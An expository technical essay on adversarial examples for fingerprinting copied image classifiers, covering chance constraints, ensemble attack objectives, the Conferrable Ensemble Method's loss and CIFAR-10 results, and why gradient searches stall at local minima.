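Research on transfer attacks usually reports the fooling rate, which is the share of examples fooling one model that also fool a particular second model. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) names it as the most popular measure. The transfer score is instead the share of models on which a single example works. The difference matters to an owner who tests a suspect model with many inputs. If ten inputs each work on nine of ten surrogates, they may all fail on the same surrogate, and the test would then miss that surrogate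 completely. Or each input may fail on a different surrogate, so that every surrogate gives the expected answer to nine of the ten.

### Chance constraints

A chance constraint requires that a condition involving something random hold with at least a stated probability. In *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2021) trace the idea to work by Charnes and Cooper in the 1950s. In one of their examples, an electricity company wants to minimize the cost of producing power while keeping the probability of a shortfall at peak demand below a limit. Cautious decision-makers typically tolerate a failure probability of 0.05 or less.

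For copied models, chance constraints replace "about 1" with explicit tolerances $\eta_S$ and $\eta_R$:

$$\Pr_{S\sim P_S}[S(x+\delta)=t]\ge 1-\eta_S,\qquad \Pr_{R\sim P_R}[R(x+\delta)=t]\le \eta_R$$

Here $P_S$ and $P_R$ are the distributions of surrogates and references. The condition on the source stays exact.

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, because nobody can write down the distribution of networks that training produces. The usual remedy is sample average approximation, which draws $N$ cases and uses their share instead:

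$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[S_i(x+\delta)\ne t]\le\eta_S$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The share of models in a list that meet a condition estimates the probability that a model from a random training run meets it. The reliability of this estimate depends on how many models are in the list and whether the search for the perturbation already used them. For $N$ surrogates and a tolerance of $\eta_S$, the number of failures allowed is $\eta_S N$, rounded down. With a tolerance of 0.05, no failures are allowed among 14 surrogates, and one is allowed among 20.

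Küçükyavuz and Jiang also review a stricter, "distributionally robust" version for cases where the distribution itself is uncertain. It requires the constraint to hold for every distribution in some set. If the set includes every mix of fine-tuned and retrained copies, the perturbation in the earlier example scores only 0.60, because every copier might retrain.

### An example with two pixels

A two-pixel example can show how the conditions interact. In this example, a model with weights $w$ answers $t$ whenever $w\cdot\delta\ge 1$, and pixel values have no limits. The source has $w=(2,1)$, a surrogate has $w=(1,2)$, and a reference has $w=(4,0)$.

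The linear formula $s/\|w\|_1$ gives a minimum infinity norm of 1/3 for the source alone, and $\delta=(1/3,1/3)$ achieves it. This perturbation also gives the surrogate a score of exactly 1, so adding the surrogate condition doesn't require a larger perturbation. But the reference gets a score of 4/3 and also outputs $t$.

Sparing the reference requires $4\delta_1<1$, so $\delta_1$ must be below 1/4. The source's condition, $2\delta_1+\delta_2\ge1$, then requires $\delta_2$ to be above 1/2. The surrogate's condition still holds, since $\delta_1+2\delta_2$ is about 1.25 near $(1/4,1/2)$. The reference condition therefore raises the necessary norm from 1/3 to just over 1/2, and a budget of 0.4 would no longer be enough. There is no smallest solution, because the reference scores exactly 1 and outputs $t$ at $(1/4,1/2)$, but solutions exist arbitrarily close to that point.

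If we add a second reference with weights $(0,4)$, keeping its score below 1 requires $\delta_2<1/4$. With both entries below 1/4, the source's score is less than $2/4+1/4=3/4$, so the source cannot answer $t$. A larger budget does not help, because the source's score is always half of one reference's score plus a quarter of the other's. It cannot reach 1 while both of theirs are below 1.

Allowing one of the two references to answer $t$ makes the problem solvable again, at a norm of just over 1/2. The solutions now form two groups, one near $(1/4,1/2)$ and one near $(1/2,1/4)$. The table gives each model's score. A model answers $t$ if its score is at least 1.

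| Perturbation | Norm | Source | Surrogate | Reference (4,0) | Reference (0,4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| (0.24, 0.52) | 0.52 | 1.00 | 1.28 | 0.96 | 2.08 |
| (0.52, 0.24) | 0.52 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 2.08 | 0.96 |
| (0.38, 0.38) | 0.38 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

The last row is the midpoint of the two solutions above it, and both references output $t$ there. Every path from one group of solutions to the other breaks a condition. *Chance-Constrained Set Multicover Problem* (2024) describes this as a general difficulty with chance constraints, whose solutions can form a non-convex and even disconnected set. A search that moves in small steps and keeps to valid solutions stays in the group it starts in, even if the other group contains a smaller perturbation.

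With linear models, an exact method is to choose which references to give up, find the smallest perturbation that spares the rest, and repeat for every possible choice. *Nonparametric Estimation of Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization* (2020) similarly describes sample average approximation as selecting the best subset of samples with enough total probability. The number of cases grows from two, for two references with one failure allowed, to about 75 million for a hundred references with five failures allowed. Küçükyavuz and Jiang describe formulations with a yes-or-no variable for each sample, which let standard solvers avoid checking every case separately. These formulations rely on linear conditions, which neural networks do not provide.

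### Averages in place of the share

The share of models that answer $t$ changes only in jumps, as a single model's label does, so a gradient search needs a smooth replacement. The simplest is an average over the optimisation ensemble, the models whose gradients the search uses. The average can be of probabilities, logits or losses, and the choice affects the result.

Take three surrogates and three candidate perturbations:

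- Under A, every surrogate gives $t$ a probability of 0.49 and a rival class 0.51.
- Under B, every surrogate gives $t$ a probability of 0.40 and two rivals 0.30 each.
- Under C, two surrogates give $t$ a probability of 0.98 and the third gives it 0.04, with the remainder on a single rival.

In the table, each model's margin is the log ratio of the probability of $t$ to that of its strongest rival, and the margin loss uses $\kappa=0$.

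| | Share answering $t$ | Mean probability | Mean cross-entropy | Mean margin | Mean margin loss | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.49 | 0.71 | −0.04 | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| B | 1 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 1.06 | −3.18 |

Only B works on all three surrogates, yet it has the lowest mean probability. A has the best cross-entropy but works on none of them. C has the best mean margin because its two large successes outweigh its one large failure. B ranks first on margin loss and worst margin.

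The same mismatch works in the other direction for references. A search that lowers their mean probability of $t$ from 0.49 to 0.40 could raise the share of them that answers $t$ from 0 to 1.

The mean probability $m$ does limit the share of failures once it is close enough to 0 or 1. A surrogate that fails to answer $t$ gives it a probability of at most 1/2, since some other class is at least as probable. The share of surrogates that fail is therefore at most $2(1-m)$, and a mean of 0.95 guarantees that at least 90% of them answer $t$. But with $k$ classes, a reference can answer $t$ with a probability barely above $1/k$, so the share of references that do is only guaranteed to be below $km$. To guarantee a share below 10%, the mean has to fall to 0.01 with ten classes and to 0.001 with 100. An average probability is therefore a much weaker guide for references than for surrogates, which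 matters for the Conferrable Ensemble Method of Lukas and colleagues because its objective multiplies an average over surrogates by one minus an average over references.

Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, give two reasons why attacking the average of several models' scores works poorly. First, a model that already gives a wrong answer still contributes to the gradient, which pulls the search away from perturbations that would fool the others. Second, a perturbation can fool the average without fooling every model, as C illustrates. An average of logits also gives more influence to models with larger logits.

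They tested this on five ImageNet networks with 100 images, counting any wrong answer as a success for the attack and limiting perturbations to 0.8 in the 2-norm. For each image, they recorded the highest accuracy among the five networks, then averaged over the images. This average was 55% for an attack on the averaged logits and 36% for an attack on averaged losses that drop to zero once a network is wrong. The two attacks also used different optimisers, so the choice of average may not explain the whole difference.

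### Minimising the worst model's loss

The worst margin put B first in the table because it is positive only when every surrogate answers $t$. A search can target the worst case directly by minimising the largest loss in the ensemble. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, do this with adjustable weights on $K$ models:

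$$\min_{\delta}\;\max_{w}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K}w_iF_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(w_i-\frac1K\Big)^2$$

Here $F_i$ is the attack's loss on model $i$, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The second term penalises unequal weights. Without it, all the weight would go to the model with the largest loss, and the search could become unstable as the worst model changed from step to step. A very large $\gamma$ gives the plain average again.

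As long as no weight reaches zero, the best weights for a fixed perturbation are

$$w_i=\frac1K+\frac{F_i-\bar F}{\gamma}$$

where $\bar F$ is the average loss. With four models, losses of 2, 1, 1 and 1, and $\gamma=3$, the hardest model gets a weight of 1/2 and the others get 1/6 each. Wang and colleagues do not solve for the weights exactly. They alternate between one projected gradient step on $\delta$ and one step on the weights, so the extra computation is small. They prove that the method approaches a stationary point if the losses are smooth enough and the steps small enough, but such a point need not be the best solution.

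They attacked four classifiers of handwritten digits with an infinity-norm budget of 0.2, again counting any wrong answer as a success. Equal weights fooled all four classifiers at once on 48% of images, and adaptive weights did so on 90%. With equal weights, two of the classifiers were almost always wrong, but the other two kept accuracies of 41% and 35%. Adaptive weights cut these to 7% and 6%, while raising the accuracy of the two classifiers that were easier to fool by at most about one percentage point. *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients* (2019) reports a similar advantage for adaptive weights when attackers can only query the models.

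In these experiments, every goal was to fool a model, so the goals did not conflict. They can conflict when the ensemble includes references. In the two-pixel example with both references, let each model's loss be the amount by which it violates its condition, which is $1-w\cdot\delta$ for the source and surrogate and $w\cdot\delta-1$ for the references. The smallest possible worst loss is 1/7, at $\delta=(2/7,2/7)$. There the source and surrogate score 6/7 and do not answer $t$, while both references score 8/7 and answer $t$, so all four models violate their conditions. The perturbation (0.24, 0.52) satisfies three of the four conditions, but its worst loss is 1.08. A worst-case objective suits a requirement that every model comply, but it can be a poor substitute for a requirement that nearly all comply when full compliance is impossible.

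The conditional value-at-risk lies between the average and the worst case, because it averages the loss over only the worst share $\eta$ of cases. *A Proximal DC Algorithm for Sample Average Approximation of Chance Constrained Programming* (2023) calls it the most famous approximation to a chance constraint. With 20 surrogates and $\eta=0.1$, it averages the two worst losses. If the loss is the margin with its sign reversed, the condition is that this average is at most zero. A perturbation whose two worst margins are −1 and 3 meets the condition, although it fails on one surrogate. If the two worst margins are −3 and −1, it does not meet the condition, even though the original constraint allows two failures.

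This approximation is conservative, meaning any perturbation that satisfies it also satisfies the original constraint. However, it can reject every solution. In the two-pixel example with one reference failure allowed, the worst half of the two references is a single reference, so the approximation requires both to be spared, and no perturbation satisfies it. The approximation is also meant to make the problem convex, but it fails to do so for neural networks because their losses are not convex in $\delta$.

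### Why the problem is hard even for linear models

Better objectives cannot remove all the difficulty. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, give a short argument that finding the best attack on a mixture of classifiers is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. They take $L$ linear classifiers with weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_L$ and the input $x=0$, whose correct label is +1. A perturbation fools classifier $k$ if it makes the score $\theta_k\cdot\delta$ negative, so the best attack solves

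$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\frac1L\sum_{k=1}^{L}\mathbf 1[\theta_k\cdot\delta<0]$$

(Their formula has $\le 0$, but then $\delta=0$ would already count as fooling every classifier, so the argument needs the strict inequality.)

We can treat each $\theta_k$ as a data point and $\delta$ as the weights of a linear classifier that should put as many of these points as possible on its negative side. Finding the linear classifier with the fewest errors on a dataset is known to be NP-hard, so finding the best attack is too. Meunier and colleagues use the 2-norm, but the argument also holds for the infinity norm. The size of the budget does not matter, because shrinking $\delta$ does not change the sign of any score.

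The difficulty arises only when no perturbation fools every classifier. If one does, linear programming finds it quickly, just as it finds a line that perfectly separates two groups of points. For linear models, fooling nearly all classifiers can therefore be much harder than fooling all of them when a perturbation that does so exists. Perdomo and Singer prove that if some perturbation within the budget fools every model in a set of two-class linear models, projected gradient descent on a weighted sum of margin losses brings that sum as close to its minimum as desired.

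Perdomo and Singer prove their own hardness theorem, but it concerns the less relevant task of finding a perturbation whose weighted share of fooled classifiers exactly equals a given number. In the instance they use for the proof, fooling every classifier is trivial, because any perturbation with all positive entries does so.

Their exact method for linear models searches one convex region of inputs for each combination of predicted classes. With $n$ classifiers and $k$ classes there are $k^n$ regions, so the work grows quickly with $n$. Five classifiers and three classes give 243. Fixing a target $t$ removes some of this work, since the source and surrogates must all predict $t$. But with ten classes, each reference can avoid $t$ by predicting any of the other nine. For the 18 references that Lukas and colleagues train for CIFAR-10, that makes $9^{18}$ combinations, or about $1.5\times10^{17}$,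 even if the models were linear. However, the hardness results concern the worst case and do not show that the models an owner actually trains are hard instances.

### Mixing several perturbations

When no single perturbation fools every model, an attacker can do better by choosing among several at random. Perdomo and Singer treat this as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker chooses a probability distribution $q$ over perturbations within the budget, and an opponent chooses a classifier from a known set $\mathcal C$. The attacker wants the highest chance of a wrong answer on whichever classifier resists best:

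$$\max_{q}\;\min_{c\in\mathcal C}\;\Pr_{\delta\sim q}[c(x+\delta)\ne y]$$

A one-dimensional example from Meunier and colleagues shows why randomising helps. A point at 0 belongs to the negative class, and the attacker can move it by at most 1. One classifier computes $-x-1/2$ and the other $x-1/2$, and each labels a point positive when its result is positive. Moving the point to −1 fools only the first, and moving it to 1 fools only the second. No position fools both, so an opponent who knows the attacker's fixed choice can always pick a classifier that resists it. If the attacker instead chooses −1 or 1 by tossing a fair coin, whichever classifier the opponent picks is wrong half the time.

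Perdomo and Singer use the multiplicative weights algorithm to find a good distribution. It starts with equal weights on the classifiers. In each round, it finds the perturbation that fools the largest weighted share of classifiers, then lowers the weights of the fooled classifiers. In the one-dimensional example, a move to −1 lowers the weight of the first classifier, so the next move is to 1, which evens out the weights again. After the last round, the attacker picks one of the perturbations found uniformly at random.

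The guarantee rests on strong assumptions. The attacker must know every classifier in full, and the algorithm needs an "oracle" that returns the best perturbation for any set of weights, which can be NP-hard to find. For neural networks, Perdomo and Singer replace the oracle with 40 steps of projected gradient descent, which carries no guarantee. Even with a perfect oracle, their bound requires 644 rounds to come within 0.1 of the best achievable chance on five classifiers. They ran 30 rounds, for which the bound allows an error of 0.46, but they observed much faster convergence.

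On the five ImageNet networks, mixing perturbations lowered the accuracy of the most resistant network from 36% to 24%. On five linear classifiers of handwritten digits, where an exact oracle was available, it lowered the accuracy of the most resistant classifier from 30% to 17%. The second drop is due to randomising alone, because the single perturbation was already the best possible.

Perdomo and Singer's problem has no target class and no models that must remain unfooled, and Lukas and colleagues' problem requires one perturbation per input, so a mixture does not solve it. But an owner who sends many inputs to a suspect can include several perturbed versions of the same photograph. In the two-pixel example with both references, sending (0.24, 0.52) and (0.52, 0.24) makes the source and surrogate answer $t$ both times and each reference only once. If the reference (4,0) answered $t$ on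 neither input, the average conferrability score would be the same, but the reference (0,4) would answer $t$ on both and look exactly like a copy.

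## A method for reaching surrogates while sparing references

Lukas and colleagues build their search around the conferrability score. With $s$ for the share of surrogates that give the target class $t$ on a perturbed input $x'=x+\delta$, and $r$ for the share of references that do, the score is

$$\text{Confer}(x';t)=s\,(1-r)$$

The score runs from 0, for example when all models or none answer $t$, to 1, when all the surrogates and none of the references do. If surrogates and references answer $t$ at the same rate $p$, the input doesn't help detect copies, yet its score is $p(1-p)$, which reaches 0.25 when half of each group answers $t$. A score above 0.25 is possible only if a larger share of surrogates than of references answers $t$. A lower score can occur whether or not the rates differ. For example, 0.24 could mean that 40% of each group answers $t$, or that every surrogate and 76%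 of the references do.

The product $s(1-r)$ guides a search better than the simpler difference $s-r$ because it increases more with progress on whichever condition is further from being met. Suppose 90% of surrogates and 80% of references answer $t$. Raising the surrogates' share by 0.1 adds only 0.02 to the product, while lowering the references' share by 0.1 adds 0.09. Either change would add 0.1 to the difference.

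### From C-BIM to the Conferrable Ensemble Method

Attacks that fool one model and spare another existed before this work. The survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020) describes a "friend-safe" attack on two models, whose loss sums a term for the model to fool, a term for the model to spare and a term for the size of the change. Lukas and colleagues extend the idea to two groups of models, hoping that the result generalizes to models outside both groups.

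Their 2020 method, C-BIM, is a conferrable version of the basic iterative method. It keeps the small steps and the clipping, but takes its gradient from an ensemble of surrogates and references instead of from the source alone. The published version of 2021 replaces it with the Conferrable Ensemble Method, or CEM, which works as follows on CIFAR-10:

1. Train 18 surrogates of the source model and 18 references.
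2. Run the perturbed image through all 36 models and average the class scores within each group.
3. For each class, multiply the surrogates' average by one minus the references' average, and apply softmax to the ten products.
4. Compute a loss from the result and from the source model's own output, then change the image with the Adam optimiser to lower that loss.
5. Clip the perturbation to the budget $\varepsilon$ and go back to step 2.
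6. When the search ends, keep the image if its conferrability score is at least 0.95.

Adam, an optimiser mostly used for training networks, keeps running averages of each pixel's gradient and squared gradient, and bases each step on the first divided by the square root of the second. Its first step changes every pixel by about the same amount, like a sign step. Later steps are smaller for pixels whose gradient keeps changing sign.

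Steps 2 and 3 in symbols, with $S_i(x')$ and $R_i(x')$ standing for a model's whole list of class scores rather than its single answer, are

$$\bar S(x')=\frac1{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18}\text{Dropout}\big(S_i(x')\big),\qquad \bar R(x')=\frac1{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18}\text{Dropout}\big(R_i(x')\big)$$

$$E(x')=\text{softmax}\big(\bar S(x')\,(1-\bar R(x'))\big)$$

Here, dropout sets each score to zero with probability 0.3, and the usual implementation divides the remaining scores by 0.7 to keep the average the same. In a typical step, about five of the 18 surrogates contribute nothing to the average for a given class, and this group changes from step to step. A perturbation that depends on a few particular models will therefore do badly on many steps.

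Suppose all 36 models, without dropout, correctly classify a photograph of a dog with certainty. The product for dog is $1\times(1-1)=0$, and for every other class it is $0\times(1-0)=0$. All ten products are equal, so $E$ gives each class 0.1. If a perturbation makes every surrogate classify the photograph as aeroplane while the references still classify it as dog, the product for aeroplane rises to 1 and the others stay at 0. If the references also classify it as aeroplane, the product for aeroplane returns to 0.

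### The three terms of the loss

CEM minimises

$$L=\alpha\,H\big(1,\max_i E(x')_i\big)-\beta\,H\big(M(x),M(x')\big)+\gamma\,H\big(M(x'),\bar S(x')\big)$$

where $H(p,q)=-\sum_i p_i\log q_i$ is the cross-entropy, $M(x)$ here means the source's class probabilities, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are weights.

The $\alpha$ term is the negative logarithm of the ensemble's highest output. It falls when any class has a high average output among surrogates and a low one among references. It is the only part of the loss that involves the references.

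The $\beta$ term favors perturbations that move the source away from its prediction on the original image. Without it, the search could minimize the $\alpha$ term with an image that separates copies from independent models but doesn't fool the source. For example, if the source and surrogates kept predicting dog while all the references switched to cat, the product for dog would be 1 and the $\alpha$ term would be as low as it can go.

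The $\gamma$ term penalizes disagreement between the surrogates and the source. The ensemble $E$ leaves out the source model, so without this term the surrogates could agree on aeroplane while the source predicted ship. Because the surrogates' scores are averaged before the logarithm, a few failures add little to the term. If the source and 17 of the 18 surrogates give aeroplane a probability of 1, while the last surrogate gives it 0.0001, the term is $-\log(17/18)$, or about 0.06. Averaging the 18 separate cross-entropies would give 0.51 because of that one surrogate. Averaging the scores first is a sensible choice for a condition that only nearly all surrogates must meet.

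The $\alpha$ term has an odd property, which a short calculation (not one from the paper) brings out. Suppose the models output probabilities and ignore dropout. The ten products then lie between 0 and 1, and softmax gives its highest output when one product is 1 and the other nine are 0:

$$\max_i E(x')_i\le\frac{e}{e+9}\approx0.23$$

Even a perturbation that meets every condition perfectly therefore gets an ensemble output of only 0.23. The $\alpha$ term would be zero only at an output of 1, so its lowest value is $-\log 0.232$, or 1.46. Its highest is $-\log 0.1$, or 2.30, when all ten products are equal.

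The $\alpha$ term does not have to reach zero to be useful, because the perfect perturbation still gives its lowest value. But its narrow range matters when the terms are added together. Going from no conferrability to perfect conferrability lowers the $\alpha$ term by 0.84, while the $\beta$ term can fall indefinitely. If the source gave dog a probability of 1 on the original image, the $\beta$ term equals $\beta$ times the logarithm of the probability it gives dog on the perturbed image. Cutting that probability from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the logarithm by 2.3, although the source misclassifies the image in both cases.

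With equal weights, slightly raising the source's confidence that the image is not a dog therefore improves the objective more than failing on every reference could worsen it. Making the $\beta$ term constant beyond a certain margin, as Carlini and Wagner's loss is beyond $\kappa$, would remove this incentive.

### Choosing the target after the search

CEM runs an untargeted search, with no target class in any of the three terms. It then sets $t$ to whatever wrong class the source model outputs at the end, so the condition $M(x+\delta)=t$ holds automatically. The surrogates and references are scored against that class.

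Lukas and colleagues' reason is that targeted attacks are harder to optimise. They are harder still when the target has to carry over to other models. On ImageNet, adversarial examples transfer with their intended class far less often than with any wrong class, and *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) notes that many transfer studies therefore don't measure whether the intended class carries over. An untargeted search can settle on a class that surrogates easily mistake the given photograph for. With a random target, the owner might use the whole budget trying to make surrogates classify a dog as a ship when they would much more readily classify it as a horse.

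As with any easily reached class, the references may also tend towards this one. CEM offers some protection, because the $\alpha$ term selects the class with the highest product, and a class that the references also tend towards has a low product. But the $\beta$ term rewards any wrong class equally.

### Keeping only the best inputs

The final filter's threshold of 0.95 allows no exceptions if the score counts the answers of the same 18 surrogates and 18 references. A single surrogate that misses $t$ would lower the score to $17/18=0.944$, and so would a single reference that gives $t$. An image can therefore pass only with a score of exactly 1, which means all 36 models behave as required.

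A later fingerprinting method selects its inputs by a different measure. Geng and colleagues work with small groups of related inputs, so that each model has a matching rate for each group. They compute the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of this rate over a set of pirated models and a set of independent ones, and rank the groups by Cohen's $d$, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are:

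$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{pirated}}-\mu_{\text{independent}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\big(\sigma_{\text{pirated}}^2+\sigma_{\text{independent}}^2\big)}}$$

Cohen's $d$ takes account of how consistent the models are, which the conferrability score does not. Suppose one group of inputs has mean matching rates of 0.9 on pirated models and 0.5 on independent ones, with standard deviations of 0.1. Another has means of 0.9 and 0.3, with standard deviations of 0.3. Multiplying the pirated mean by one minus the independent mean, as in the conferrability score, gives 0.45 for the first group and 0.63 for the second. Cohen's $d$ ranks them the other way, at 4 and 2, because the second group's matching rates on pirated and independent models overlap much more.

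For a single input the advantage mostly disappears, because each model either matches or does not, so the standard deviation depends only on the share that matches. An input that works on all surrogates and half the references has the same $d$ (1.41) as one that works on half the surrogates and no references. Both also have the same conferrability score, 0.5.

Geng and colleagues also keep a fixed number of the highest-ranked groups rather than everything above a threshold, so they always get a full fingerprint, even if all the candidates are mediocre. With a threshold of 0.95, an owner may have to run many searches to collect enough inputs, but knows that each one behaved as intended on the available models.

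### CIFAR-10 results and the effect of the budget

Lukas and colleagues tested CEM's CIFAR-10 examples on five surrogates and five references that CEM had not used.

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Surrogates answering $t$ | References answering $t$ | Conferrability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.24 |

The scores agree with the shares, since $0.85\times(1-0.42)=0.493$ and $0.98\times(1-0.75)=0.245$. This check is slightly stronger than it seems, because an average of products generally differs from the product of the averages. If half the inputs fooled all ten models and the other half fooled none, both shares would be 0.5 and the same calculation would give 0.25, but every input would score 0. So either the reported scores come from the averages, or the inputs that fooled more surrogates were not noticeably more likely to fool references.

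At the smaller budget, $\varepsilon=0.01$, the surrogate condition is fairly close to being met, but the reference condition is not. A model unrelated to the source gives the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess among ten classes. The gap between surrogates and references is still 43 percentage points, which an owner who pools many inputs might well be able to use. At the larger budget, almost every surrogate gives this answer, but so do three in four references. The score of 0.24 is below the 0.25 that an uninformative input can reach, so the remaining gap of 23 points is visible only when the shares for the two groups are reported separately.

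A larger budget makes the result worse, even though every perturbation of size 0.01 or less is also allowed under a budget of 0.15. A search that always found the best score on these ten models would therefore do at least as well with 0.15 as with 0.01.

CEM lowers a loss that only partly reflects the score, and the $\beta$ term keeps rewarding movement away from the original class until the perturbation budget runs out. The image cannot go far past the source's decision boundary with a budget of 0.01, but it can with 0.15. The search also does not use the ten test models, and a larger set of perturbations gives it more ways to satisfy its own 36 models without satisfying others.

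Going further in the wrong direction also affects the references because independently trained models have much in common. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) gives a simple explanation for models that are linear in some fixed set of features. It shifts an input along the line from the average feature values of its own class towards those of another class. The shift uses no information about any particular model, but a large enough shift fools every model whose weights point in roughly the same direction as that line. This was true of the weights of all the models the paper examined.

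The length of the shift needed to cross a model's boundary depends on the angle $\theta$ between the model's weights and the line of the shift. If the point lies at distance $m$ from the boundary, the shift must have length $m/\cos\theta$. Suppose the point is at distance 1 from the boundaries of both the source and a reference, with cosines of 0.9 and 0.5. Fooling the source then takes a shift of length 1.11 and fooling the reference takes one of length 2, so a shift of 1.5 fools only the source, while one of 3 fools both. A small budget can therefore separate the two models even in a direction they share, but a large budget separates them only if the search finds a direction they do not share.

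In many image tasks the class averages are close together, so a fairly small shift can fool every model. The same paper also constructs a task on which adversarial examples do not transfer between linear and quadratic models, so models can be easy to fool without transfer occurring. References that are very different from the source may be easier to spare than those that resemble it.

Work on fingerprints describes the same trade-off. Geng and colleagues say that inputs placed deep inside the target class's region survive changes to the model better but are less specific to that model. Yang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the size of a perturbation, beyond which independent models may give the same output. The problem statement asks for the smallest perturbation, which helps meet the reference condition as well as keeping the change invisible.

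### The earlier results on CINIC

In the CINIC comparison in the 2020 version of the work, C-BIM averaged 0.469, the basic iterative method 0.197, and the Carlini and Wagner attack 0.115. Since C-BIM is built on the basic iterative method, the difference between their scores is fairly good evidence that including surrogates and references in the search helps. C-BIM's score is also high enough to establish that, on at least some inputs, surrogates gave the target class more often than references did, while the other two scores are too low to establish this.

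The Carlini and Wagner attack and the basic iterative method probably score low for different reasons. The Carlini and Wagner attack stops close to the source model's decision boundary, where even a surrogate's output may well differ from the source's. The basic iterative method goes further past the boundary, so its examples transfer to more surrogates but also to more references. The scores alone are not enough to confirm this explanation.

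In that version the score rises with $\varepsilon$, whereas in the 2021 CIFAR-10 results it falls. The dataset and the search method both changed between the two. The meaning of $\varepsilon$ may have changed too, because the earlier experiments used rescaled colour channels, where the same value is a smaller change to the picture.

The two trends are compatible if the score first rises and then falls as the budget grows. With no budget, hardly any surrogate gives a wrong class and the score is close to 0. A small increase makes the surrogates, which are nearer to the source, give wrong classes, and a much larger one does the same to the references. The 2020 experiments may have covered the rising part of this curve and the 2021 experiments the falling part. Confirming this would require running both methods on the same models and the same pixel scale. A good value of $\varepsilon$ from one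 set-up should not be carried over to another.

### How much the weights matter

Lukas and colleagues also varied the weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.025, 300 Adam steps and 50 inputs for each setting. The weights they use in the rest of the paper gave a conferrability score of 0.40. Settings with a small $\alpha$ scored about 0.20, and the best setting reached 0.49.

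The result for small $\alpha$ is expected from the loss. With the $\alpha$ term nearly gone, nothing in the search protects the references, so the attack only fools the source and makes the surrogates agree with it. If every surrogate agreed with the source, a score of 0.20 would mean that 80% of the references did too. Including references in the optimisation ensemble therefore makes a difference on CIFAR-10, as it seems to have done on CINIC.

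The gap between the default and the best setting is harder to interpret. With 50 inputs, the standard error of an average score could be as large as 0.07, so a difference of 0.09 might be partly luck (less so if every setting used the same 50 inputs, since each input is then compared with itself). The highest score in a grid is also likely to be slightly too high, because choosing the highest favours lucky settings. Still, the default was evidently not tuned for the best score, and an owner who uses CEM has reason to try other weights on a few models set aside for tuning.

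With the default weights, the score was 0.49 at a budget of 0.01, 0.40 at 0.025 and 0.24 at 0.15, which fits a steady decline as the budget grows. Better weights at 0.025 raised the score to the level that the default reached at 0.01. So at least part of the decline seems to come from the balance of the loss, and an owner may be able to reverse that part without making the perturbation smaller.

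## Why the search stops at poor local minima

A gradient search stops at a local minimum, where no small step lowers the loss. If the problem were convex, every local minimum would be the best solution. Neural networks make it non-convex, and the best perturbation may lie in a direction that raises the loss at first.

### A network with two hidden units

Two hidden units are enough to cause the trouble. A ReLU unit, the most common kind in image classifiers, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose that only one pixel can change, by an amount $\delta$ between −1 and 1, and that the margin of the target class is

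$$m(\delta)=-3+2\,\text{ReLU}(\delta+1)+9\,\text{ReLU}(-\delta-0.2)$$

At $\delta=0$ the margin is −1, so the model does not output $t$. The margin reaches zero at $\delta=-0.4$ and $\delta=0.5$, so the smallest successful perturbation is just past −0.4. But the slope at $\delta=0$ is 2, because the second unit is off there, so a gradient search moves right and stops at 0.5, which is 25% farther from zero than −0.4. The linear estimates in FMN and FAB also point to 0.5. The successful perturbations form two separate intervals, and the model does not output $t$ at 0.05, halfway between them.

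A third unit can make the search fail altogether. Adding $-5\,\text{ReLU}(\delta-0.3)$ to the margin makes it peak at −0.4 when $\delta=0.3$ and fall after that. The search stops at this peak without finding a solution, although the one at $\delta=-0.4$ still exists.

A perturbation that works gives only an upper bound on the minimum size, since a smaller one may exist. A failed search doesn't show that no perturbation works, just as a failed search for bugs doesn't show that software has none, a comparison Mura and colleagues make. Croce and Hein note that finding the minimum is NP-hard for all but trivial classifiers. This hardness arises even with one model, whereas with linear models it came from having several that no single perturbation could fool.

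### Exact methods

Once we fix which units are on and which are off, a ReLU network is linear, and linear programming can find the smallest perturbation for that pattern. In the two-unit example, the margin is $-1+2\delta$ while the second unit is off, and it reaches zero at $\delta=0.5$. While that unit is on, the margin is $-2.8-7\delta$, and it reaches zero at $\delta=-0.4$. The smallest perturbation therefore has size 0.4. But $n$ units can have up to $2^n$ on-off patterns, or about 17 million for 24 units, so exact methods need ways to avoid checking most of them.

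Mixed-integer programming gives each unit a variable $b$ that must be 0 or 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe a unit with input $z$ between known bounds $l$ and $u$, and output $y$, by four linear conditions:

$$y\ge z,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\le z-l(1-b),\qquad y\le u\,b$$

Setting $b=0$ forces $y=0$, and setting $b=1$ forces $y=z$. To minimise the infinity norm, the solver minimises $\varepsilon$ subject to $-\varepsilon\le\delta_i\le\varepsilon$ for every input, which needs no further 0-or-1 variables. The target condition is also linear, because it only requires the logit of $t$ to be at least as high as every other logit.

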